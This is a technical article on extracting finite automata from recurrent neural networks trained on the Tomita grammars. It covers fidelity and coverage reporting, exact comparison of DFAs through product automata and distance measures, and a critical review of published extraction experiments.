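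The score also depends on how the sample mixes string lengths. On grammar 5, rejecting every string scores 50 per cent at length ten. On all strings of 4 to 12 symbols, the range Wang and colleagues used for this grammar, it scores 66.6 per cent, because grammar 5 accepts no strings of odd length. If the experimenter picks a length from this range at random and then a random string of that length, it scores 72.2 per cent, because odd lengths then make up four-ninths of the sample instead of a third. Zuurmond describes a common sampling rule that favours short strings even more, and warns that L* will not learn a pattern found only in strings that the rule rarely produces.

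Rare strings can also be the ones that matter most. Mayr trained an LSTM on sequences of actions in an online shop, such as opening a session, adding a product to the cart and buying. In random testing, it made one error on 16,000 sequences. But it missed one of the shop's basic rules and accepted a sequence in which the customer emptied the cart and then made a purchase. Most of the extracted automata rejected that sequence.

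### Strings the automaton cannot process

A clustering method records only the transitions it observes. If the sampled strings never produce a transition from a cluster on a particular symbol, the automaton lacks that transition and can't process any string that requires it. The share of strings it can process is called its coverage. L* avoids this problem because it finds a next state for every state and symbol before it constructs a candidate DFA.

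Suppose an automaton extracted for grammar 4 is correct except that it has no arrow for a 1 that follows two 0s. It can process 601 of the 1,024 strings of length ten, and it labels all of them correctly. If the experimenter leaves out the other 423 strings, its accuracy is 100 per cent. If the experimenter counts them as errors, it is 58.7 per cent. If the experimenter treats a missing arrow as a rejection, it is 68.2 per cent, because 97 of the 423 strings are outside the language and so are correctly rejected. All three conventions are defensible, but the first is misleading unless the paper also reports the coverage of 58.7 per cent.

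### What a fidelity figure needs beside it

Readers need to know how the experimenter chose the test strings: the range of lengths and how often each occurred, the share of strings that the network accepts, and whether the rejected strings were random or near misses. They also need the number of test strings and the number of disagreements, since a disagreement on one string in 200 can still round to a fidelity of 1.00. If the experimenter used the same strings to build the automaton or to choose among several candidates, the limits above don't apply as they stand. The report should also give the spread of results over repeated extractions, and coverage whenever the automaton might be incomplete.

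The score of a trivial automaton is just as useful and takes almost no computation. In the verification paper, Wang and colleagues report a fidelity of 0.40 for a DFA extracted on grammar 7 from a multiplicative-integration network, which multiplies the input and the old hidden state together. The network's own accuracy was 0.99. A DFA that rejects everything would have had a higher fidelity, about 0.5 on balanced strings and considerably more on random ones. On grammar 4, the DFA extracted from the same kind of network had a fidelity of 0.69, which is better than rejecting everything on balanced strings but worse on random strings of length 20.

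A complete report can be short. With invented numbers, it might read: "After fixing the automaton, we drew 10,000 new strings, with lengths spread evenly from 1 to 50 and half of them accepted by the network. The automaton processed every string and disagreed with the network on 12, all of which the network accepts. An automaton that rejected every string would agree with the network on 50 per cent of them." A reader can infer that the disagreement rate for strings drawn in this way is below about 0.19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence, and that every error in the sample was a string the automaton rejected and the network accepted.

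## Automaton size and distance between machines

Two DFAs can be compared exactly, without sampling strings. One algorithm decides whether they are equivalent, and another counts the strings of any given length on which they disagree. In the example here, the target is grammar 4, which rejects every string containing 000, but the extracted automaton rejects only strings containing 0000. It therefore wrongly accepts every string whose longest run of 0s has length three, and makes no other errors.

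### Size as a yardstick

An extracted automaton can contain redundant states, so researchers minimise it before counting its states. *An introduction to finite automata and their connection to logic* (2010) explains that this takes two steps, deleting every state that no string reaches and then merging states that no string separates. A string separates two states if it leads to acceptance from one and rejection from the other.

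After minimisation, a DFA's number of states depends only on the language it accepts, not on how it was extracted. The minimal DFA for "no 000" has four states, counting the sink, and the one for "no 0000" has five, so the sizes are enough to show that the two languages differ. Different languages can also have minimal DFAs of the same size, as grammars 4 and 5 do with four states each.

An extracted DFA with too few states merges some prefixes that the target distinguishes. Perhaps the clusters were too coarse, L* stopped before finding a counterexample, or the network itself learned a simpler language. Surplus states that remain after minimisation can reflect the network's actual behaviour, in which case removing them would lower fidelity, or they can be noise from the extraction.

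The number of surplus states is also a poor guide to the number of errors. Suppose an extracted DFA follows grammar 4 except that it also rejects the string 1111111111. It mislabels only that string, but its minimal version needs 15 states, eleven more than grammar 4 requires, because it has to count an opening run of 1s up to ten. A DFA that forbids 0000 instead of 000 has only one extra state and mislabels infinitely many strings.

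A small DFA need not be readable either. The number of transitions is the number of states times the number of symbols, so a five-state DFA has 10 transitions over {0, 1} but 50,000 over a vocabulary of 10,000 words. Even with 10 transitions, the language can be hard to describe. Suppose the five states form a circle, 0 moves every state one step round, and 1 swaps two neighbouring states and leaves the other three alone. Strings can then rearrange the states in all 120 possible ways. It is easy to trace a string through this diagram, but the language has no obvious description like "no 000". At the other extreme, extraction by quantisation, which divides the hidden space into cells, has produced automata with 60,000 states.

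### The product of two machines

The standard way to compare two DFAs exactly is to build their product, a DFA that runs both machines on the same string. Each state of the product is a pair, with one state from each machine. The product starts in the pair of start states, and each input symbol updates both states in the pair. A pair is a disagreement if one of its states accepts and the other rejects. The two DFAs are equivalent if and only if the product cannot reach a disagreement from its start state.

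In the example, each state can take its name from the number of 0s just read, with S for the sink. The target has states 0, 1, 2 and S, and the extracted automaton has 0, 1, 2, 3 and S, which makes 20 possible pairs. The product reaches only eight of them:

| Pair (target, extracted) | A string that reaches it | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | empty string | both accept |
| (1, 1) | 0 | both accept |
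| (2, 2) | 00 | both accept |
| (S, 3) | 000 | disagreement |
| (S, 0) | 0001 | disagreement |
| (S, 1) | 00010 | disagreement |
| (S, 2) | 000100 | disagreement |
| (S, S) | 0000 | both reject |

A breadth-first search of the pairs first finds a disagreement at (S, 3), so 000 is the shortest string that distinguishes the two machines. The same search can compare two extracted automata with each other, such as any two of the six different DFAs that Mayr obtained from one LSTM.

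A small automaton can explain the difference between two DFAs better than their shortest distinguishing string. *Deciding minimal distinguishing DFAs is NP-complete* (Martens, 2023) gives two DFAs whose shortest distinguishing string is the letter *a* repeated seven times. A two-state automaton also distinguishes them, by describing a family of strings that only one of the two machines accepts in full. But deciding whether such an automaton exists with at most *k* states is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

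### Why 511 strings can prove equivalence

An experimenter can also prove that two complete DFAs with known state counts n and m are equivalent by comparing their labels on every string of length at most n + m − 2. If the machines differ at all, they differ on at least one of these strings. Bordais and Neider (2025) give a proof in *Learning DFAs from Positive Examples Only via Word Counting*.

The comparison treats the two machines, with n and m states, as one collection of N = n + m states and sorts these states into groups in rounds. Round 0 has two groups, the accepting states and the rejecting states. In round i, two states stay in the same group if no string of at most i symbols separates them.

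A string of i + 1 symbols separates two states exactly when its first symbol takes them to two states that the remaining i symbols separate. Each round's grouping therefore depends only on the one before, so once a round changes nothing, no later round does. Until then, every round adds at least one group. The sorting begins with two groups and can never have more than N, so it stops changing by round N − 2. So if any string separates two states, some string of at most N − 2 symbols does. This applies to the two start states, so if the machines disagree on any string, they disagree on one of at most N − 2 symbols.

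In the example, N is 9, and the number of groups grows from 2 to 3, 4, 5 and 8, then stops. The string 000 separates the two start states in round 3, below the limit of 7.

If two five-state DFAs over a binary alphabet disagree on any string, they disagree on one with at most eight symbols. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 256 = 511 such strings, so two five-state machines that agree on all of them agree on every string. Five states is the largest size among the Tomita grammars. The product automaton gives a weaker limit. *Remarks on Separating Words* (Demaine, Eisenstat and colleagues, 2011) points out that the shortest path to a disagreement need not visit any pair of states twice, so its length is at most nm − 1 for machines with n and m states. For two five-state machines that limit is 24, and there are more than 33 million binary strings up to that length to check.

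Two machines with n and m states that accept different languages always disagree on some string of length at most n + m − 2, and this limit cannot be lowered in general. In a binary version of an example from Bordais and Neider, one of two five-state machines accepts strings with exactly three 0s, and the other accepts strings in which the number of 0s leaves remainder 3 when divided by 5. Of the 511 binary strings of length at most 8, only 00000000 distinguishes them. A random sample of 300 of these strings would miss it about two times in five.

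The limit applies to the shortest disagreement of either kind. The shortest error of one chosen kind, such as a string that the extracted automaton accepts and the target rejects, can be much longer. *Decidability and Shortest Strings in Formal Languages* (2011) constructs two binary DFAs, with n and m states, whose shortest jointly accepted string has length nm − 1. Swapping acceptance and rejection in one of them makes that string the shortest error of one kind. If each machine has five states, the string has 24 symbols.

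### Why the argument does not reach the network

The proof needs a limit on the number of states in both machines, and there is no useful limit for a network. In exact arithmetic, a recurrent network's hidden state can take infinitely many values. On a computer, fifty hidden units stored as 32-bit numbers can take at most 2^1600 combinations of values. The theorem then applies, but using it requires checking every string up to a length of roughly 2^1600. An extracted automaton and a network that agree on all 511 binary strings of length eight or less can still disagree on a string of length nine.

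Software testers face the same difficulty when they compare a model with a program whose internals they cannot see. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov, in *Automated Comparison of State-Based Software Models*, explain that testing cannot generally prove that the two are equivalent, because the program may have extra states that the tests never reach. Testers therefore assume a maximum number of extra states, k. The W-method, a standard technique from the 1970s, builds its tests by combining one string that leads to each state of the model, every string of up to k + 1 symbols, and a few endings that tell the model's states apart.

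For grammar 4, the strings leading to the four states can be the empty string, 0, 00 and 000, and the endings can be the empty string, 0 and 00. Allowing one extra state gives at most 4 × 7 × 3 = 84 tests, including 000, which distinguishes grammar 4 from the 0000 machine. Allowing twenty extra states gives about 50 million by the same formula. When comparing two DFAs, the experimenter can find k, the number of extra states, by counting, but for a network k has to be guessed.

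Agreement up to a fixed length is therefore a different finding from equivalence, and a paper should report the two separately. *Tensorized Automata* (Balakrishnan, Trivedi and Chaudhuri, November 2026) does so. Its system starts from a task description that is already an automaton, rather than extracting one from a trained network, and uses a neural network to help compile it into a small machine made of Boolean matrices, with 16 slots for states. The same question still applies, which is whether the resulting machine has the right language.

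Balakrishnan and colleagues first report how many compiled machines agree with the target on every string of up to six symbols, which is 5,461 strings for a four-letter alphabet. A version of the system that learns part of the compilation passed this test on 139 to 143 of 149 simple tasks, depending on the training run. They tested equivalence separately, on tasks made by combining two others. For tasks that require both parts and were sure to fit in the 16 slots, the same version produced an exactly equivalent machine for 25 of 30 pairs, and a version that copies more of the original automaton did so for all 30. They state that agreement on bounded strings does not establish equivalence, and that a search for a counterexample that runs out of resources must count as unresolved.

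Some benchmark targets have minimal DFAs with 144 states, and two machines of that size can agree on every string of up to 285 symbols and still differ. Even for tiny machines, testing every string of up to six symbols can miss a difference. For example, a DFA that forbids seven 0s in a row and one that forbids eight first disagree at length seven.

### Counting disagreements

An extracted DFA with one wrong label fails an equivalence test just as one that is wrong half the time does. A graded distance needs a count of the disagreements. Bordais and Neider compute such counts one string length at a time. To count the strings of length ℓ + 1 that end in a state q, they take each state p with transitions into q, multiply the number of strings of length ℓ that end in p by the number of those transitions, and add the products.

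The rule also works on the product. In the example, of the eight strings of length three, four end in the pair (0, 0), two in (1, 1), one in (2, 2) and one in (S, 3). After one more step, two strings of length four, 0001 and 1000, end in disagreeing pairs. For lengths five to ten, the numbers of strings ending in disagreeing pairs are 5, 12, 27, 59, 127 and 269. Counting them for length 100 takes a hundred rounds of additions, although there are about 10^30 strings of that length.

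At length ten, the machines disagree on 269 of 1,024 strings, or 26.3 per cent. The share peaks at 31 per cent at length 18, then falls to 15.5 per cent at length 50 and 2.7 per cent at length 100, and approaches 0 as length increases. The extracted automaton follows the same wrong rule at every length, but it appears to improve because long random strings almost always contain 0000, and both machines reject such strings. From length 16 onwards, a one-state DFA that rejects everything would disagree with the target less often than the 0000 machine does.

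A common remedy is to ignore the strings that both machines reject. The Jaccard distance does this by dividing the number of disagreements by the number of strings that at least one machine accepts. At length 10 this is 269 / 773, or 34.8 per cent. At length 100 it is 99 per cent, because only about one in a hundred of the strings that the extracted automaton accepts avoids 000. For these two machines, the share of all strings on which they disagree approaches 0 as strings get longer, while the Jaccard distance approaches 1.

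*Regular Language Distance and Entropy* (Parker, Yancey and Yancey, 2016) examines whether such distances converge as string length grows, and finds that they often do not. For example, the Jaccard distance between all strings over the single letter a and those of even length is 0 at every even length and 1 at every odd length. Counting all strings up to a given length does not solve the problem. Over two letters, the distance between all strings and even-length strings then alternates between values near 1/3 and 2/3. The paper therefore averages the distances for maximum lengths 1 to n, and proves that this average converges for any two regular languages as n grows.

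The drawback is that the limit is usually 0 or 1. It can fall strictly between them only if both languages, their overlap and their disagreements all grow at the same exponential rate. For example, a DFA that accepts every string is at distance 2/3 from grammar 6, which accepts a third of long strings. In the running example, however, the number of strings without 0000 grows by a factor of about 1.928 with each extra symbol, compared with 1.839 for grammar 4, so the distance is 1, the same as between two languages with no string in common.

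Parker and colleagues propose another measure, the entropy sum. It adds the entropy (the base-2 logarithm of that growth factor) of the strings that only the target accepts to the entropy of the strings that only the extracted automaton accepts. It ranges from 0 to 2 for a binary alphabet. In the example, the target accepts no strings that the extracted automaton rejects, and the number of strings that only the extracted automaton accepts grows as fast as the number of all strings without 0000, so the distance is log₂ 1.928, or about 0.95. The distance from the target to the DFA that rejects everything is only 0.88, the entropy of grammar 4, so this measure places that DFA closer to the target than one that forbids four consecutive 0s instead of three.

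A discounted sum avoids limits altogether. Let d(ℓ) be the share of disagreements at length ℓ, and choose a number γ between 0 and 1. Then

D = (1 − γ) × (d(0) + γ d(1) + γ² d(2) + …)

is the probability of a disagreement on a random string whose length is itself random, with an average of γ / (1 − γ). It is 0 only if the machines are equivalent, since every length has some weight. With an average length of 10 it gives 17.2 per cent for the example, and with an average length of 100 it gives 11.0 per cent. The choice of γ is a choice of test distribution, so this distance is really an exact version of a sampled score.

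The table compares the target with the 0000 machine and with the DFA that rejects everything.

| Measure | Forbids 0000 | Rejects everything |
|---|---|---|
| States (target has 4) | 5 | 1 |
| Shortest distinguishing string | 000 | empty string |
| Share of disagreements, length 10 | 26.3% | 49.2% |
| Share of disagreements, length 100 | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| Jaccard distance, length 10 | 34.8% | 100% |
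| Jaccard distance, length 100 | 99.0% | 100% |
| Averaged Jaccard distance, limit | 1 | 1 |
| Entropy sum | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Discounted sum, average length 10 | 17.2% | 61.7% |
| Discounted sum, average length 100 | 11.0% | 12.4% |

Disagreements at short lengths and discounted sums both rank the two machines as most people would. For an extraction study, a table of disagreements at several lengths is more useful than any limit, and it takes very little computation once the product automaton is built.

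### Matching states and arrows

All of these distances compare how machines label strings. Walkinshaw and Bogdanov also compare the machines' state diagrams. Their algorithm, LTSDiff, scores each pair of states by the similarity of their incoming and outgoing arrows and, recursively, of their neighbouring states. It starts from the clearest matches and works outwards. An arrow counts as shared if it has the same symbol in both machines and joins matched states. Structural precision is the fraction of the extracted automaton's arrows that are shared, and structural recall is the fraction of the target's arrows that are shared.

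Their diagrams leave out the sink. Without it, the target in the example has five arrows and the extracted automaton has seven. If states are matched by their number of recent 0s, all five of the target's arrows are shared, so recall is 5/5 and precision is 5/7, or 71 per cent. LTSDiff with its default settings instead pairs the target's state 2 with the extracted automaton's state 3, because neither has an outgoing arrow for 0. Only four arrows are then shared, so recall drops to 4/5 and precision to 4/7. Counting the sinks and matching by recent 0s gives a recall of 7/8 and a precision of 7/10. A structural score therefore depends on the matching method and on the treatment of the sink, so a paper should report both.

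This comparison also shows where the error is. Under the natural matching, the two surplus arrows are the ones into and out of state 3, where the extracted automaton allows one 0 too many. For DFAs, the comparison must also check which states accept, because two machines with identical arrows can disagree on every string, as the machines for an odd and an even number of 1s do. Equivalent machines can also have different diagrams, which is another reason to minimise first.

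Walkinshaw and Bogdanov tested two methods for reconstructing a state machine from recorded behaviour, using a model of a file-transfer client. A Markov method had a language precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.53, while a state-merging method had a precision of 0.47 and a recall of 0.80. The Markov method scored higher on the F-measure, which combines precision and recall (0.68 against 0.59), but lower on the average of the accuracies on accepted and rejected strings (0.76 against 0.85). It also recovered more of the state diagram, with a structural precision of 0.70 against 0.50. No single score would have shown that the two methods got different parts of the diagram right.

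State-level comparison is also possible without extracting an automaton. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, test networks that predict the next symbol against a known DFA. One test takes two prefixes that lead to the same DFA state and checks whether the network allows the same continuations after both. The other takes two prefixes that lead to different states and checks whether the network correctly identifies the continuations allowed after one but not the other.

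If the 0000 machine stood in for the network, it would pass the first test perfectly on grammar 4 because its states are consistent. Its recall on the second test would be 0 because it places every boundary one symbol too late. For example, 00 is a valid continuation after 1 but not after 0, and the 0000 machine allows it after both.

Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions from taxi rides in Manhattan, where the DFA is the street map. The transformers predicted a valid next turn nearly 100 per cent of the time. But the street map the researchers reconstructed from these predictions contained streets with impossible orientations, and the transformers' route planning broke down when detours were added.

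## Extraction experiments on the Tomita grammars

Every Tomita grammar has a known minimal DFA, so an experimenter can tell exactly whether an extraction recovered the target. Research groups have run this test since the early 1990s with different networks, training data and extraction methods, and their results conflict. In 2018, for example, one group recovered grammars 5 and 6 from only two of five kinds of network. That same year, another group recovered all seven grammars from GRUs, one of the kinds that had failed in the first group's experiments.

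### Cutting the hidden space into cells

In 1992, Giles and colleagues extracted DFAs from second-order networks by dividing each hidden unit's range into equal intervals. With two intervals per unit, the hidden vector (0.6, 0.4, 0.2) falls into cell (1, 0, 0), because only its first value is above 0.5. Each cell the network visits becomes a state.

Omlin and Giles used the same partition in 1996. As Weiss and colleagues describe it, the method starts in the cell of the network's initial vector, feeds the network each symbol in turn, and adds every new cell it reaches. The first vector to land in a cell fixes that cell's label and transitions, even if later vectors in the cell behave differently. With two intervals per hidden unit, Omlin and Giles's eight-unit networks had only 2^8 = 256 cells, so a search could cover all of them.

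Kolen objected in 1994 that two nearly identical hidden vectors in a recurrent network can end up far apart after a few symbols. If both vectors lie in one cell, that cell seems to have two next states for the same symbol, although the network is deterministic. The extracted machine would then depend on the experimenter's choice of cells as much as on the network.

### Second-order networks and k-means

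Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) tested how much such choices matter in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*. They trained ten second-order networks on each grammar, using strings of 3 to 15 symbols and a different random initial hidden vector for each network. All ten labelled every test string correctly. They then clustered the hidden vectors with k-means for each k from 3 to 15, which gave 130 extractions per grammar, and counted a DFA as correct if it labelled every test string correctly. The success rate averaged 75 per cent across the seven grammars, ranging from 50 per cent on grammar 3 to 100 per cent on grammar 1.

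The range of k caused some of these failures. Clustering with k clusters cannot produce a DFA with more than k states, and grammar 3 needs five states. The 20 runs with k = 3 or 4 therefore could not succeed, which limited the success rate on grammar 3 to at most 85 per cent. The DFA that Wang and colleagues drew for this grammar has six states, which would lower the maximum to 77 per cent. The success rates make grammar 3 look harder than grammars 5 and 6, although the networks needed far more training on those two. Once k was 8 or more, accuracy rose and varied much less between networks.

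The six-state DFA is "correct" only in a loose sense, because a minimised DFA with six states cannot be equivalent to a five-state target. The DFAs for two other grammars also had extra states, with five instead of four on grammar 4 and seven instead of five on grammar 7. Wang and colleagues explain that their data contained no strings shorter than three symbols, and that the extra states enforce this minimum length. Such DFAs pass a test on strings of 3 to 15 symbols but would fail a comparison with the target through the product automaton.

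Wang and colleagues used ten random initial vectors to respond to Kolen. The results hardly varied between the vectors at large k, so they concluded that extraction is insensitive to the initial vector. However, each vector belonged to a separately trained network, so the experiment shows that training produces well-separated clusters from many starting points. Kolen's argument concerns two nearby vectors inside one trained network, and the experiment did not follow such pairs.

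Wang and colleagues also extracted DFAs at several points during training. After ten passes through the data for grammar 3, the network labelled 99 per cent of the short test strings correctly, but only 9 per cent of 100,000 random 200-symbol strings. The DFA extracted at that point labelled all the long strings correctly. On grammar 5, neither the network nor the DFA was reliable until between 750 and 800 passes, when both reached perfect accuracy.

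The 100 per cent score on grammar 3 is less impressive than it looks, because a DFA that rejects every string would have scored the same. Almost every random string of 200 symbols breaks the grammar's rule, and the test set kept the natural proportions of accepted and rejected strings.

The same problem affects an experiment with very small networks. Wang and colleagues trained networks of nine hidden units on grammars 3 and 4 and extracted incorrect DFAs, which were 93 and 98 per cent accurate on short strings. As the test strings grew from 20 to 200 symbols, the networks made more mistakes and the DFAs made fewer, until the DFAs were more accurate than the networks. Wang and colleagues suggest that extraction could help networks to handle long strings. They also give the likely reason the DFAs improved, which is that the share of rejected strings rises with length and the incorrect DFAs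 reject most of those strings too. The DFAs were also poor descriptions of the networks on long strings, where the two diverged.

### Five kinds of network

In a 2018 comparative study, Wang and colleagues repeated the 130 extractions for Elman, second-order, multiplicative-integration, LSTM and GRU networks. They gave each kind of network roughly 1,220 weights for most grammars, 10,502 for grammar 6 and 30,100 for grammar 5. Every network reached 100 per cent accuracy on its training strings.

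All five kinds of network did well on grammar 1. On the other grammars, most success rates were below 50 per cent. On grammars 5 and 6, only the second-order and multiplicative-integration networks ever yielded a correct DFA. Many of the failures do not show in the average accuracy. For example, only about one in ten of the DFAs extracted from Elman networks on grammar 2 was correct.

Wang and colleagues attribute the successes to multiplicative interactions between the input and the hidden state. In a second-order network, each input symbol selects its own weight matrix, so the update is h′ = g(W₀h) after a 0 and h′ = g(W₁h) after a 1. This resembles a DFA, which has a separate set of transitions for each symbol. In an Elman network, both symbols share one matrix, and the symbol only adds a fixed vector before the nonlinearity. Grammar 5 is hard for such a network because each symbol must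 switch the parity of its own count and leave the other parity unchanged. A multiplicative-integration network falls between the two designs.

This does not explain the results for the LSTMs and GRUs, which learned the training strings fastest. Wang and colleagues suggest that their hidden vectors may not form separate regions, and that the gates may distinguish states that k-means, a distance-based method, merges. Another possible cause for the LSTM is that it also carries a cell state from step to step, while Wang and colleagues describe clustering only hidden vectors. Two strings that produce the same hidden vector but different cell states would then be clustered together.

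### Four flipped labels

To test fidelity, Wang and colleagues retrained all five kinds of network on grammars 3, 4 and 7 after flipping four training labels. They then used k = 20 to extract one DFA from each network. The table gives the share of test strings on which the DFA and its network agreed.

| Network | Grammar 3 | Grammar 4 | Grammar 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
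| Elman | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Multiplicative integration | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| GRU | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LSTM | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

These figures come from a single trial, so one unlucky clustering could account for any of them. They suggest that the extraction failed, although Wang and colleagues conclude that multiplicative-integration networks are more sensitive to wrong labels. On grammar 7, that network was still about 99 per cent accurate despite the wrong labels, so a DFA that disagrees with it on 60 per cent of strings must be wrong on most strings.

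Fidelity rose when Wang and colleagues increased k from 6 towards 30, which also suggests that the clustering was too coarse for this network. Extracting at k = 20 from the same kind of network trained without flipped labels would show whether the noise contributed.

### Seven grammars in under two seconds each

Also in 2018, Weiss and colleagues trained one GRU network per grammar, with two layers of 100 hidden units. They kept only networks that correctly labelled every training string and at least 99.9 per cent of a development set, which contained strings of up to 28 symbols. Their version of L* returned the correct DFA for each of the seven grammars in under two seconds. They used the same settings for every grammar, so they did not have to choose a number of clusters for each one.

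The experiment shows that DFAs for grammars 5 and 6 can be extracted from GRUs, which a reader of the comparative study alone might doubt. Because the experiment used one network per grammar, it does not give a success rate comparable to the 130-run figures.

### State merging and extra training

Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, returned to the Elman network. They trained networks with 100 hidden units on 100,000 strings of 100 symbols, using the correct label for every prefix of each string.

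To extract a DFA, they took 300 new strings of ten symbols, about half from the language and half random. They built a tree with one state for each prefix of these strings, labelled by the network. They then merged any two states that had the same label and whose hidden vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.99. Finally, they applied standard minimisation.

The threshold has a geometric reason. In a well-trained Elman network, many hidden values lie close to −1 or 1. If all 100 values were exactly −1 or 1, two vectors that differed in a single value would have a cosine similarity of 0.98, so a threshold of 0.99 would merge only identical vectors. Merrill and Tsilivis prove a version of this for networks that are only nearly saturated. Let d be the number of hidden units and 1 − κ the similarity threshold, and suppose that each hidden vector, scaled to length one, lies within ε of its fully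 saturated version. Two vectors above the threshold then represent the same state whenever

√κ < √2 (1/√d − ε).

With d = 100 and κ = 0.01, the condition holds if ε is below about 0.029. If the threshold is too loose, the method merges too many states. With κ = 0.5 on grammar 2, the extracted DFA accepted only the empty string.

Merrill and Tsilivis repeated the extraction with five different samples of strings. They recovered the correct DFA every time on grammars 1 to 6 and in three of five runs on grammar 7, where accuracy averaged 99.6 per cent. They also ran k-means with 20 clusters on the same networks. It found the correct DFAs for grammars 1 to 6, but on grammar 7 it gave a one-state automaton that scored 57 per cent.

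Training the networks for longer made extraction easier, even after their accuracy could no longer improve. For grammar 6, Merrill and Tsilivis compared the same network after 2 and 20 passes through the data. It scored 100 per cent on the development set both times, but extracting the correct DFA took far fewer strings after 20 passes. On grammars 1 to 6, the size of the merged machine before minimisation also tended to fall with further training, though it occasionally jumped sharply.

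Merrill and Tsilivis's tentative explanation is that the weights keep growing, which pushes the hidden values towards −1 and 1 and leaves the network with fewer distinct states. Van Rossem and Saxe saw states merge in their parity network as it began to generalise. In the Tomita networks, merging seems to have continued after the networks generalised perfectly. Two networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how easy it is to extract a DFA from them.

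### Networks with learned states

Wang and Niepert (2019), in *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks*, built the states into the network instead of looking for them afterwards. Their network learns k special vectors s₁, …, s_k along with its other weights. After each symbol it computes an ordinary hidden vector u, and then gives each special vector a weight

αᵢ = exp(u·sᵢ / τ) / (exp(u·s₁ / τ) + … + exp(u·s_k / τ)).

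The network continues from the weighted average α₁s₁ + … + α_k s_k instead of from u. The temperature τ controls how concentrated the weights are. At a low temperature, one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, so the network jumps between the points s₁, …, s_k much as a DFA jumps between its states. An experimenter can then read off the states without clustering.

Wang and Niepert applied this to GRUs with 100 hidden units and k = 50. They recovered the correct minimal DFA for grammars 1 to 4 and 7, and the networks used only as many of the 50 vectors as the grammar needed. They ran the full experiment only on grammars that an ordinary GRU could learn to 100 per cent training accuracy within an hour. Neither the ordinary GRU nor the modified one reached 100 per cent on grammars 5 and 6. The modified GRU reached 97.2 per cent on the training strings and 96.8 per cent on the validation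 strings, and it did not yield a correct DFA. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks to Extract Automata and Explain Predictions* (Wang, Lawrence and Niepert, 2022) describes the same five successes.

The networks failed to learn grammars 5 and 6, since there was no clustering step that could have caused the failure. Wang and Niepert suggest trying two-layer networks, which Weiss and colleagues had used.

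### Method, size or training

The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Study | Networks | Training strings | Extraction | Grammars recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2017 | Second-order | 3 to 15 symbols | k-means, k from 3 to 15 | All, in 75% of runs on average |
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | Five kinds | Up to 16 symbols | k-means, k from 3 to 15 | 5 and 6 from two kinds only |
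| Weiss and colleagues, 2018 | Two-layer GRU | Mixed lengths | L* | All |
| Wang and Niepert, 2019 | One-layer GRU with learned states | Up to 22 symbols | Read from the network | 1 to 4 and 7 |
| Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022 | Elman | 100 symbols, every beginning labelled | State merging | 1 to 6 always, 7 in three of five runs |
| Merrill and Tsilivis, 2022 | Elman | 100 symbols, every beginning labelled | k-means, k = 20 | 1 to 6 |

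Network size probably explains little of the conflict over grammars 5 and 6. For grammar 5, the comparative study's limit of 30,100 weights gives a GRU just under 100 hidden units. The networks of Weiss and colleagues had 100 per layer, though with two layers they had roughly 90,000 weights in all. The Elman networks are closer in size. The weight limit gives them about 100 hidden units for grammar 6, the same as in Merrill and Tsilivis's networks, and about 170 for grammar 5, which is more than theirs. Yet k-means failed on the comparative study's Elman networks in 2018 and succeeded on Merrill and Tsilivis's in 2022.

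These two results also weaken the architectural explanation. Both groups used Elman networks and k-means but trained the networks very differently. For grammar 5, Wang and colleagues used about 3,000 strings of 4 to 12 symbols, with one label each. Merrill and Tsilivis used 100,000 strings with 101 labels each, about ten million in all, and kept training for some 20 passes after the networks became perfect. They also allowed a few more clusters but found that the exact number mattered little. Training is therefore the most likely reason for the different results, although neither group varied it on its own. So the 2018 finding that DFAs for grammars 5 and 6 can't be extracted from Elman networks applies to the networks as they were trained, not to Elman networks in general.

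The extraction method also matters, at least on grammar 7. When Merrill and Tsilivis applied state merging and k-means to the same networks, state merging nearly always worked, while k-means collapsed to a single state.

For GRUs, it is unclear whether the difference in extraction results comes from the method or the training. L* has a clear advantage because it builds its states from the network's labels. If two prefixes need different states, the network will label them differently after some shared suffix, however close their hidden vectors are. L* would therefore still work if the hidden vectors of gated networks did not form separate clusters. But Weiss and colleagues also kept only networks that did well on strings of up to 28 symbols, while the comparative study trained on strings of at most 12 symbols for grammars 5 and 6. Running both k-means and L* on each group's GRUs would settle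 the question with four small experiments.

### How much of the score comes from the network

A perfect result on a Tomita grammar can depend on only a small part of the network's behaviour. Suppose that L* learns from a network trained on grammar 4, which forbids 000. The network accepts the empty string, 0 and 1, so L* first proposes a one-state DFA that accepts everything. The shortest counterexample is 000. One common version of L* then tries every suffix of 000 (the empty string, 0, 00 and 000) after each string that might need its own state. This separates the empty string, 0, 00 and 000 into four states, and the next DFA is correct.

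The whole run uses the network's labels for only 24 different strings, none longer than seven symbols. L* would extract the same DFA from a network that labelled those 24 strings correctly and every longer string at random. Only the search for further counterexamples could reveal the difference, and when the network is nearly perfect there are almost none to find.

An algorithm that ignores the network could also score well. The target DFA labelled the training strings, so an ordinary DFA-learning algorithm might recover it directly from them, which is the task Tomita set in 1982. Merrill and Tsilivis needed only about 25 strings to recover grammar 5. They compared their method with the unmerged tree and with k-means, both of which rely on the network. Merging states by their labels alone, or using the hidden vectors of an untrained network, would be a stricter control. If the control did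 just as well, the score would be evidence that the grammar is easy to infer from examples, but would reveal little about the network.

Weiss and colleagues required networks to reach 99.9 per cent accuracy on the development set, and Wang and Niepert dropped grammars that the ordinary GRU had not fully learned. A strict threshold makes sense when the question is whether a method can recover a known machine. But it excludes the networks for which fidelity and accuracy differ, and someone inspecting a network usually doesn't know in advance that it is perfect.

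Knowing the target can also help an experimenter choose settings. An experimenter who knows that the correct automaton has five states can see that k = 4 is too small, or that a similarity threshold has merged too many states. Without a known target, those choices need some other justification, such as fidelity on fresh strings. The results Weiss and colleagues obtained with fixed settings are therefore better evidence of how extraction performs on an unknown target than the best result from several values of k.

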